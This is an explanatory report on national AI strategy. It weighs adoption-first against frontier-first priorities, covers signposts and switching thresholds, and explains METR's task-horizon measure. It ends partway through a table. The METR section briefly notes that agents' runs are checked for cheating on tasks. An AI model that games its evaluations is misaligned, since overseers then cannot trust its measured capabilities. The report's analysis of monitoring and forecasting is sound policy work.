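# Indicators for choosing between adoption-first and frontier-first national AI strategy

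## What are adoption-first and frontier-first strategies, and why does the speed of AI progress matter to the choice?

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for what it wants from artificial intelligence and how it will use money, electricity and political effort to get it. In most plans, governments promise leading research, a thriving industry, better public services and a stronger military. Because budgets and power grids are limited, every plan implies an order of priority. Two such orders dominate the current debate, which is mostly about the United States and its competition with China.

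Under an adoption-first strategy, a state prioritizes using AI at home and spreading its AI systems abroad. Under a frontier-first strategy, it prioritizes building, securing and keeping a lead in the most capable AI systems. The better choice depends on how fast AI will improve, how easily others can copy an advance, and what rivals will do, none of which is yet known for certain. Researchers and officials therefore track measurements such as the length of the tasks AI agents can complete and the price of running a model, hoping to get early evidence on these questions.

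### What a government does under each

Frontier-first and adoption-first governments differ in how they direct money and electricity. A frontier-first government pays, or encourages investors to pay, for very large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and the laboratories that conduct them. An adoption-first government spends on helping organisations such as parts manufacturers and county hospitals use existing models, through staff training, usable records, purchases by public agencies and loans to customers overseas. Training is best suited to a few enormous sites, so a frontier-first government prioritises permits and grid connections for them. Widespread use also takes a great deal of power, since every answer from a model requires some computation, but that load can be spread across many places, including allied countries.

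The two priorities conflict most over advanced chips. A frontier-first government reserves chips for its own laboratories and its allies, and forbids their sale to rivals. An adoption-first government wants foreign data centres to run on its chips and models, so it sees each refused sale as an opening for a competitor. The US government leaned both ways within a single year. The Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to computing in January 2025 and met a backlash from allies, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. The Trump administration then rescinded the rules and turned to promoting American technology overseas.

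The two strategies also call for different diplomacy and regulation. A frontier-first government works to hold together a coalition that controls the chip supply chain, and may also negotiate with its rival over dangerous systems, while an adoption-first government arranges export finance and argues over technical standards. At home, frontier-first regulation focuses on how a few companies guard their models against theft and test them before release. Adoption-first regulation has to cover thousands of organisations, because a bank or hospital will not rely on a model until it knows who is liable for its mistakes.

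Real strategies mix the two approaches. The executive orders that President Trump signed in July 2025 alongside his AI Action Plan covered both AI infrastructure and the spread of American AI abroad, according to *Experts React* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). China works on everything from chips to applications, though its policymakers aim for a useful general-purpose technology rather than human-level AI, as Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Another CSIS piece, *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, argues that the United States needs bolder measures to speed adoption while continuing to expand supply. That is surely right, but a government still has to set priorities when it decides who gets the next gigawatt of power, or whether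 to allow a chip sale that would win a foreign market and also help a competitor train better models.

### Frontier, open-weight models and benchmarks

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier laboratory is an organisation able to build them. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, so customers can use the model only through its service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run it. A state with no frontier laboratory can therefore run an open-weight model on its own hardware, and no foreign company or government can later switch it off.

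Claims about a lead need some measure of capability. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, such as mathematics questions or bugs to fix in real software. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly all of it right, and in either case the scores cannot separate a good model from a better one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare two models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so a gain of five points is meaningful only in comparison with earlier gains,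 and it does not directly show what the model could do in an office.

### Fast worlds and slow worlds

A fast world is a future in which AI progress becomes several times faster within a few years because AI does much of the research, with each generation of models doing more of the work of designing the next. A slow world is a future in which AI progress continues at about its recent pace, or slows, and its effects spread gradually. The recent pace has been very quick by the standards of other technologies, so even a slow world could be turbulent.

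The speed of AI progress can also mean either how fast the best models gain capability or how fast those capabilities change an economy or an army. The second depends on such things as training, equipment, law and habit. A laboratory might have a system that outperforms any chemist while most chemical companies still disagree about who may give it access to their data.

The gap between the two speeds seems to vary with the kind of work. In software security, the delay can be very short. Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The delay was much longer for electricity. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the South China Morning Post (2026) that electrification raised American productivity only four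 decades after the first dynamo, because the gains depended on complementary inventions such as the steam turbine.

People who argue about whether AI is "moving fast" are often talking about different speeds. A finance ministry thinking about growth should care mostly about how quickly AI affects the economy. A defence ministry may have to care about how quickly AI's capabilities themselves improve, since a few hundred specialists could use a new hacking tool long before the typical firm has changed anything.

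### Eight possible worlds

The most systematic attempt to connect these uncertainties to policy is Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026). Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems in the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", strong in some areas, weak in others, and held back for a time by limits? Will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on deployment and planning to imitate? The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman offer Washington different advice for each.

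| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main priority for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, pace development for safety, share selectively |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and harden society against misuse |
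| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, and compete on diffusion |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research, and push adoption hard at home and abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Spread safe systems and broad prosperity from a comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Win a diffusion race while keeping pace in innovation |
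| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

A frontier-first strategy best suits World One. Whoever builds the most capable systems there could gain lasting economic and military advantages, so Sullivan and Feldman consider measures that would seem extreme in ordinary times, including a mobilisation modelled on the Manhattan Project, wider use of the Defense Production Act, and export controls as tight as officials can enforce. They would also protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage, and they treat talks with Beijing on keeping superintelligence under human control as central. Sullivan told PBS in an interview (2026) that many people, including the heads of major American AI laboratories, believe we already live in this world.

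In World Eight, almost all of this would be a waste. AI resembles earlier technologies, American advances are easy to copy, and investors hesitate to fund huge training runs whose results competitors will soon match. As with 5G mobile networks, deployment and scale matter most, so Washington needs to get American and allied systems into general use before a cheap Chinese alternative takes hold. World Seven is similar, except that China is racing. There, Sullivan and Feldman would give more capital to bodies such as the Development Finance Corporation, which funds projects overseas, to help build data centres and networks around the world. They also suggest that openly releasing safe versions of important systems may serve the United States better than secrecy.

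In these cases, fast progress favours the frontier and slow progress favours adoption, but the choice also depends on how easily AI can be copied. In World Three, AI advances towards superintelligence but copying is also quick, so the leader's advantage may not last. Following would save money, but even a short period in which a rival has the stronger system leaves a country exposed, and when progress compounds, the country that arrives first also starts sooner on the next step. Sullivan and Feldman therefore recommend racing defensively, keeping research spending high while matching each advance with new protection for computer networks, infrastructure and public health. A single national champion would add little security, since others would soon copy whatever it built, and many private laboratories would fail as their profits disappeared.

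The usefulness of chip controls in World Three depends on why copying is easy. If China has developed its own alternative to American chips and the systems around them, controls are close to useless. If Chinese companies instead rely on theft, the spread of technical know-how, or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), controls can still delay them somewhat.

World Five is an exception to the rule in the opposite direction. Progress is bounded, but breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. Research therefore still merits sustained public funding, though not at emergency levels, even as adoption becomes much more urgent. Ease of copying thus deserves about as much of a strategist's attention as speed does.

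The paper proposing this scheme acknowledges that each axis is a spectrum and that policy can shift a country's position. Export controls make catching up harder, and an American breakthrough would probably push China into racing immediately. The first axis also doesn't distinguish between a country rushing toward superintelligence and one approaching it over thirty years. That difference matters enormously for this year's budget, because a government with thirty years has time to correct a mistake.

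### The case for a marathon

Ding makes the best-known argument for putting adoption first. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong kind of competition. National security circles picture a sprint that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence wins within a few years. Ding expects a "diffusion marathon" with no obvious end, in which countries compete over decades to spread AI through their economies.

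Ding starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, which can spread through a whole economy as electricity did. Such technologies add to national power mainly by raising productivity across many industries, and long-run growth supports military and diplomatic influence. The gains arrive slowly because firms must reorganise and complementary inventions must be developed, so the country that spreads a technology best can come out ahead of the country that leads in inventing it. In the South China Morning Post, Ding again uses electricity as his example, saying that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator but the United States had become the biggest user by 1970.

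He also thinks governments are looking at the wrong numbers. Research spending, university rankings and highly cited papers measure a capacity to innovate, but they are weak evidence of whether small businesses in Iowa or in the Chinese province of Qinghai can use what the best laboratories produce. Ding does not see China as the natural winner at this kind of adoption. In his newsletter post *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that the share of businesses using cloud computing is only half as large in China as in the United States, despite giants such as Alibaba Cloud.

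The historical evidence for this is substantial, and Ding's book on the subject covers more than ten general-purpose technologies. But AI might differ from all of them because it could help with its own adoption, for example by redesigning a factory, which electricity could not do. Ding responds to this objection with the case of three OpenAI engineers who tried to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor machine-written work, and their jobs became designing environments and feedback loops for AI agents. He argues that if three specialists needed that much adjustment, an entire economy or army will need far more. He may be right, but the anecdote is weak evidence either way. The team reorganised itself within a single project, much faster than electrification happened, but software engineers at an AI company are also about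 the quickest adopters there are.

The time horizon also affects the case for particular policies, such as chip controls, which may hold China back in the next few years but prompt it to develop an independent chip industry. Ding points out that if AI's main effect on national power is at least a decade away, that long-term drawback matters more and the short-term benefit matters less.

### The case for a lead that compounds

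Ding wrote his newsletter in answer to Anthropic, whose paper of May 2026 makes the frontier-first case at length. Anthropic has an interest in this case because it sells frontier models and the restrictions it recommends would fall on its competitors. Its argument still deserves attention because it explains how a lead in chips would become a lasting lead in AI. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms. As models take over more of the research, the laboratory with the best models and the most chips improves faster still. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It thinks prompt action could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

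The argument that a lead compounds is weakest where rivals can copy the leader. By Anthropic's account, Chinese laboratories were then only several months behind, and they had stayed close through smuggled chips, data centres abroad and large-scale distillation of American models. On that account, catching up had been fairly easy, and a lead would compound only if the policies the paper proposes succeeded in making it hard.

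Anthropic ranks model capability first among four fronts of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, but it concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could make up the difference by adopting them faster. It also rejects the image of a race with a finish line. It disagrees with Ding largely about timing. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028 and believes a military could field some new capabilities within weeks, while Ding thinks AI's effect on national power may be ten or more years off.

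Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined the compounding claim in economic terms in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson considers a case in which AI can do both mental and physical work, so output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth speeds up. He models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y(t) is a country's output at time t, Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so a bigger economy grows faster.

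A small example gives the flavour. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and k is such that the larger begins by growing at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. After 25 years the larger is three times the size of the smaller. After 40 years it is six times the size, and after 45 years eleven times. (At 50 years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is a reminder that it can describe only part of any real history.)

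Davidson then considers several objections to this result. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else, but the United States and its allies already have that much. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt, though a leader might accept a temporary loss. He finds the third objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. American companies would also want to sell their AI to foreign factories, such as those in Germany, which would then make the new machines there. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He also notes that most economists do not expect human-level AI to accelerate growth significantly.

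This considerably narrows the case for a frontier-first strategy. In Davidson's model, an economic lead compounds only if capability turns quickly into output and copying is difficult. A rapid rise in benchmark scores would not show that either condition holds. A brief military or cyber advantage requires less, which may be why the security argument for a frontier-first strategy tends to be stronger than the economic one.

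Some people argue that fast AI progress is instead a reason for restraint. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, recommends that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Choosing without knowing

Few governments can be confident enough about any of this to base their whole strategy on one world. Sullivan and Feldman advise them to test each policy against the world they think most likely, then against the worlds where their country is most exposed. Policies that work in several worlds, or that a government can easily reverse, become more valuable. A later RAND strategy, which Jack Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, goes further and recommends that the United States spend money now just to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

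Keeping options open is expensive, however, and governments eventually have to decide how to use the next gigawatt of power. Sullivan and Feldman therefore want intelligence agencies to track changes on each of their three axes: how fast the frontier advances, how quickly others reproduce new capabilities, and how Chinese investment shifts. Officials would use this evidence to update the odds of each world and recommend policy changes when a different one starts to look most likely.

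## What makes an indicator worth acting on?

Governments have many numbers about AI, but most could rise or fall a lot without changing an official's mind. A number becomes useful for strategy once someone works out which readings would be normal in one future and surprising in another, and what to do if they appear. A signpost is an observable indicator whose reading should change how likely a government thinks each future is. A trigger is a reading of one or more signposts, set in advance, at which the government changes policy.

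### Planning around assumptions

Signposts and triggers are both older than the current debate about AI. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) credits signposts to assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and others at RAND set out in 1993, and triggers to later work on policies designed to change over time. RAND developed the method mainly to help the US Army plan for the medium and long term, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) justifies the method on the grounds that unwelcome surprises often come from the failure of an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

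The method in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* has five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both essential to it and vulnerable to plausible events. For each one, they define signposts to warn that the assumption is failing, shaping actions to influence whether it fails, and hedging actions to prepare in case it does. For instance, a frontier-first strategy assumes that a lead in AI will last. A signpost would be how long rivals take to match a new model. Guarding model weights against theft would be a shaping action, and funding adoption as well would be a hedging action.

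Climate planners' main addition is a deadline for acting. In adaptive policy pathways, a plan is a sequence of actions, each of which works until conditions reach a tipping point. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, start from that point and count back by the lead time, the time between deciding on a policy and its taking effect. The result is the latest date at which the government can commit to the next action without a gap in protection. Even an accurate signpost may be useless if it gives its signal after that date.

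### The Thames Barrier

London's plan for managing tidal flooding is a good example because it has already been through a full cycle of monitoring and revision. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan in 2012. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes how its staff check indicators such as the condition of flood defences every five years and update the plan every ten.

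The ten-year review found that the sea was rising at about the rate assumed in the original plan, so the Environment Agency saw no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the Thames Barrier. But operators were closing the barrier more often. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), this suggested that the defences upstream might need raising before the original deadline of 2065. Frequent closures get in the way of maintenance, and a poorly maintained barrier may fail to shut when London needs it, as the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains. Higher walls upstream would let operators leave the barrier open on more high tides. The agency brought the deadline for raising them forward to 2050.

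It also brought forward the decision on what should replace or upgrade the barrier, from 2050 to 2040. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier date allows enough time for planning and approval before construction. The deadline for having the new system working is still 2070, so the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20. A better estimate of a policy's lead time can bring a decision forward by a decade even when the forecast of the danger stays the same.

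AI policy is harder than planning for sea-level rise in at least two ways. The sea rises slowly enough for a five-year review, but a government that checked its AI indicators in late 2021 and then waited five years would have missed the release of ChatGPT and everything since. More people also have a reason to manipulate AI indicators than to tamper with a tide gauge.

### Four tests

Haasnoot and colleagues want signposts to be measurable, timely, reliable and convincing to the people who must act on them, and they also want them to fit the way institutions make decisions. For the choice between adoption-first and frontier-first strategies, four questions cover most of what matters:

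1. Would the reading differ between a fast world and a slow one?
2. Would it come early enough?
3. Can anyone measure it reliably?
4. Could an interested party distort it?

An impressive reading can easily fail to distinguish a fast world from a slow one. For example, AI systems might come to do most of the work of AI research even in a slow world, because more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a reading is in a fast world than in a slow one. Even a dramatic reading is no evidence for either world if its ratio is 1.

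Early signs tend to appear close to the cause of a change. Haasnoot and colleagues contrast measures of outside conditions, such as sea level, with measures of how well a policy is performing, such as flood damage. Measures of outside conditions usually give earlier and clearer signals, but officials tend to find performance measures more persuasive, because damage is what the policy exists to prevent. Timing can also vary widely among measures of outside conditions. The Dutch analysts simulated a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. In half of their simulated histories, a statistical test detected a worsening rainfall deficit between about 2025 and 2035, but average summer river flow gave a signal only around 2035 to 2045. In AI, spending on chips is close to the cause, and years of reorganisation separate it from changes in national productivity.

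Measurements can be biased, which pushes every reading the same way, or noisy, which scatters them. Raso and colleagues note that averaging over a longer period reduces noise but also makes a signpost slower to register a change. AI benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was hard for GPT-3, which scored about 43 per cent in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to human experts, and Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Relying on users' own estimates instead is also risky. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they were actually 19 per cent slower. Those tools are now old and the slowdown may have disappeared, but the result is still a good reason to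 be wary of self-reported gains.

Developers often distort indicators by selecting what to show rather than by lying. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one people could download. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and answers. The mathematicians who wrote the questions learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's score. Both cases appear in the RAND report, which relates the wider problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Governments can also have motives for being selective, and a ministry that wants a bigger research budget will give more weight to alarming indicators.

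Few indicators pass all four tests. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, said that benchmark results are the easiest evidence to collect but the least informative. Researchers inside a company visibly making discoveries faster than before would be "a very late but also very clear signal", she said.

### From a reading to a decision

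The example below shows how strong evidence must be before it should change a strategy. All numbers in the example and its variations are illustrative.

Suppose a government follows an adoption-first strategy and puts the chance of a fast world at 30 per cent. Suppose also that a fast world always calls for a frontier-first strategy and a slow world for an adoption-first one, leaving aside how easily rivals can copy and what China does. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the government should switch once it puts the chance of a fast world above 50 per cent.

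Now a signpost gives a reading that would occur in 60 per cent of fast futures and 20 per cent of slow ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 100 possible futures, 30 are fast and 70 are slow, so the reading appears in 18 fast futures and 14 slow ones. Since 18 of those 32 futures are fast, the reading raises the probability of a fast future from 30 to 56 per cent, and the government should switch.

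A weaker reading might occur in 60 per cent of fast futures and 50 per cent of slow ones, a ratio of 1.2. It would then appear in 18 fast futures and 35 slow ones, raising the probability of a fast future from 30 to 34 per cent. The government should carry on as before, because that change is too small to justify a different strategy.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the probability of a fast world divided by the probability of a slow one:

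new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The government starts with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and needs odds of 1 to switch. A single reading must therefore have a likelihood ratio of at least 2.3 to justify switching on its own. An official can calculate this threshold before spending anything on monitoring, and can drop any indicator that could never help reach it, either alone or combined with others.

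The absence of an expected reading also matters. If the stronger signpost does not appear, 12 fast and 56 slow futures remain, and the probability of a fast world falls to 18 per cent. Governments are likely to neglect this evidence, since a missing signal does not prompt anyone to call a meeting.

The method's main weakness is the source of its ratios. Nobody has observed a fast world, so there is no record of how often a given reading precedes one, and experts must rely on models and judgement. If the true ratio in the example were 2 rather than 3, the probability would reach only 46 per cent and the government should not change strategy. The starting estimate matters just as much: an official who began at 15 per cent would be at 35 per cent after the stronger reading. Writing the ratios down in advance doesn't make them correct, but it makes it harder for people to interpret a reading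 as confirming what they already believed.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The 50 per cent switching point depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. Let W be the cost of going frontier-first in a world that turns out to be slow, and M the cost of staying adoption-first in one that turns out to be fast. With a probability p of a fast world, switching is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W. The switching point is therefore

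p* = W / (W + M)

| Relative cost of the mistakes | Switching point | Likelihood ratio needed, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Missing a fast world is twice as costly | 33% | 1.17 |
| Missing a fast world is three times as costly | 25% | None: the government should already have switched |
| A false alarm is twice as costly | 67% | 4.7 |

The weak reading in the second row, with a ratio of 1.2, is just enough to change the strategy, but the strong reading in the last row, with a ratio of 3, is not enough to change it.

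Much of the argument about AI strategy is about W and M, or how bad each kind of mistake would be. Many people hold that governments should prepare for early transformative AI because being caught unready would be much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously, but they warn that the harm from excessive caution is easy to underrate, since nobody can count the innovations that never happened, and that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending. The formula supports their warning. If someone claims that missing a fast world would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the switching point falls to 1 per cent, and hardly any evidence could change the decision. The government is then acting on its estimate of how bad each mistake would be rather than on its signposts, so that estimate deserves at least as much scrutiny as the data.

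### When two indicators agree

A second alarming reading adds evidence, but often not much. Two readings are independent if, within a given world, seeing one makes the other no more or less likely. But if two readings are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 9, and the government's probability estimate in the example rises from 30 to 79 per cent.

AI indicators are rarely independent. A coding benchmark and a measure of how long a software task an AI agent can finish both depend on programming skill, so a laboratory that trains its models hard on software will raise both, in a slow world as well as a fast one. Their joint ratio might be only 4, which would raise the government's estimate to about 63 per cent. The second reading would then have raised the odds by a third instead of tripling them, and an official who counted it at full value would be overconfident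 by 16 percentage points.

Raso and colleagues call the result "an illusory sense of confirmation", and Haasnoot and colleagues also ask planners to correct for it. A practical way is to suppose that the world is slow and the first reading has already come in, then ask how surprising the other reading would be. If it would not be very surprising, it adds little.

Indicators can also be more informative in combination. In Raso and colleagues' example, a river's flood defences may withstand either heavier rain or the spread of hard surfaces, but not both together. The automation of AI research seems similar. A rising share of automated work is ambiguous by itself, as is a short burst of progress, which could come from a large purchase of chips. If automation rose and progress then sped up by more than the extra chips could explain, that would be much harder to reconcile with a world of slow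 AI progress.

### Switching, and switching back

A government with a single switching point could keep starting and cancelling programmes as new results moved its estimate between 48 and 53 per cent. Sarma and colleagues object that this is expensive, because research takes years to mature and computing infrastructure takes a long time to build.

The remedy is to count the cost of changing strategy. Suppose either mistake would cost 100 units and the change costs 20. Moving to a frontier-first strategy is worthwhile only if 100p − 100(1 − p) is greater than 20, so p must be above 60 per cent. Moving back is worthwhile only if p is below 40 per cent. Between those thresholds, the government should keep its current strategy. The single reading that led to 56 per cent would no longer justify a move to frontier-first, but the pair of correlated readings that led to 63 per cent would.

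Thresholds should be lower for steps that a government can easily undo. If, for example, reserving a site and a grid connection for a future data centre would waste 5 units in a slow world and save 45 in a fast one, the earlier formula gives a switching point of 5 / (5 + 45), or 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance of a fast world at 30 per cent should already have made the reservation.

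Haasnoot and colleagues suggest calling a trend strong when the statistical test gives a p-value below 5 per cent, moderate at 5 to 15 per cent and weak up to 25 per cent. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least that marked if nothing had really changed.) Weak signals may be enough for research and preparation, while large, long-lived investments normally need stronger ones. For example, when the Dutch flood programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed, it commissioned more research and did not change its building schedule. But if a defence takes 20 or 30 years to build and the danger is great, a government may have to act on a weak signal, because a strong one would come too late.

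Some policies are also harder to reverse than they look. A government can easily repeal a ban on chip exports, but if the rival has built its own chip industry in the meantime, as Ding fears, repeal will not remove that industry.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", triggers that change policy automatically. They observe that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that their designers expected to last, yet no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They prefer triggers that oblige a government to reassess its assumptions, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

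That is sensible for a decision as large as changing national strategy, but a review can end with officials explaining the evidence away. The case for an automatic trigger is stronger for cheap preparatory steps, because a mistake does little harm and a delay may do a lot.

### Proposed sets of indicators

Cotra has made some of the most specific proposals for early warning of a fast world. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she suggested that each company report its highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not it had a product to launch. Companies usually publish these scores when they release a model, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could be far ahead of anything the public had seen.

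Cotra puts more weight on evidence of what AI does inside the laboratories. Chief executives often announce the percentage of code that AI writes, but humans may still check all of it, which limits the pace. Cotra would rather know what share of proposed changes to a company's code AI systems both mostly write and mostly review. She also wants to track how much higher-level decision-making companies hand over to AI. For progress to become extremely fast, she argues, AI would have to do most of the management and approval as well as the work. These measures have a better likelihood ratio than a count of lines of code, because a world of slow progress could easily contain a lot of machine-written code but would be less likely to contain laboratories that had largely stopped supervising it.

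Her list also includes randomised trials, in which a company would give some teams a new AI tool before others and compare their output. She would look for the same effects in chip design, chip manufacturing and the making of chip-making equipment, since a fast world that depended on software alone might run short of hardware. She is also enthusiastic about a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, the institute asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters for detailed predictions over periods from six months to five years. This is close to writing down likelihood ratios in advance, because people with different expectations commit themselves to different near-term predictions that can later be checked against results.

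Much of this information is not yet publicly available, partly because fewer people have tried to produce it than have tried to build benchmarks. In late 2023 Cotra, then working for a large philanthropic funder, invited proposals for better benchmarks and, separately, for other kinds of evidence such as surveys and trials. The call for benchmarks drew many applications, far more than the other call. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on benchmarks to looking for a lost object under a streetlight because it is easy to see there, even though the object may be elsewhere.

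Sarma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the field in early 2026. They found no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability. Annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrived in the late 2020s, so they propose dashboards that combine many frequent measurements, including the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code those agents write and their error rates. Their table of things to monitor covers reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, investment in computing and capabilities with security implications.

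Companies hold the best of these numbers and have reasons to keep them private. Cotra notes that a laboratory reporting very rapid discoveries would invite rivals to copy it, while one reporting slow progress would worry its investors. An independent body could publish only an industry average, but there are so few leading laboratories that outsiders might still guess each one's figures. A government agency could collect the data in confidence. Cotra thinks this would be better than nothing, but she doubts that a small staff could interpret the data quickly or persuade the public to accept costly action based on evidence nobody else could examine.

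## What does growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete show?

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each step. METR rates agents by their task horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and is about a working week for the best models of late 2026.

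Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart of this growth helped build support for slowing AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. But the sign of a fast world would be doubling times that keep getting shorter, which is much harder to detect than a steep rise. A steep rise alone is not evidence of a fast world, because the horizon has lately doubled every few months and could keep doing so in a slow world too.

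### How METR measures a horizon

METR's task suite has 228 tasks in the version it introduced in January 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and a typical task gets about four attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate.

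Agents then attempt each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100 per cent) to each agent's results. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time for the task, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

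The number α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how sharply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At 50 per cent success the left side is zero, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on METR's original suite. With that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have about a 65 per cent chance of completing an 8-hour task and a 35 per cent chance of completing a 32-hour one. Its 80 per cent horizon would be a little over three hours, about a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about five minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the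 result.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. The 50 per cent success rate is an average, so an agent's chances can differ widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task will therefore help less than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

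### From seven months to four

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite and recalculated the trend. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95 per cent intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
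|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

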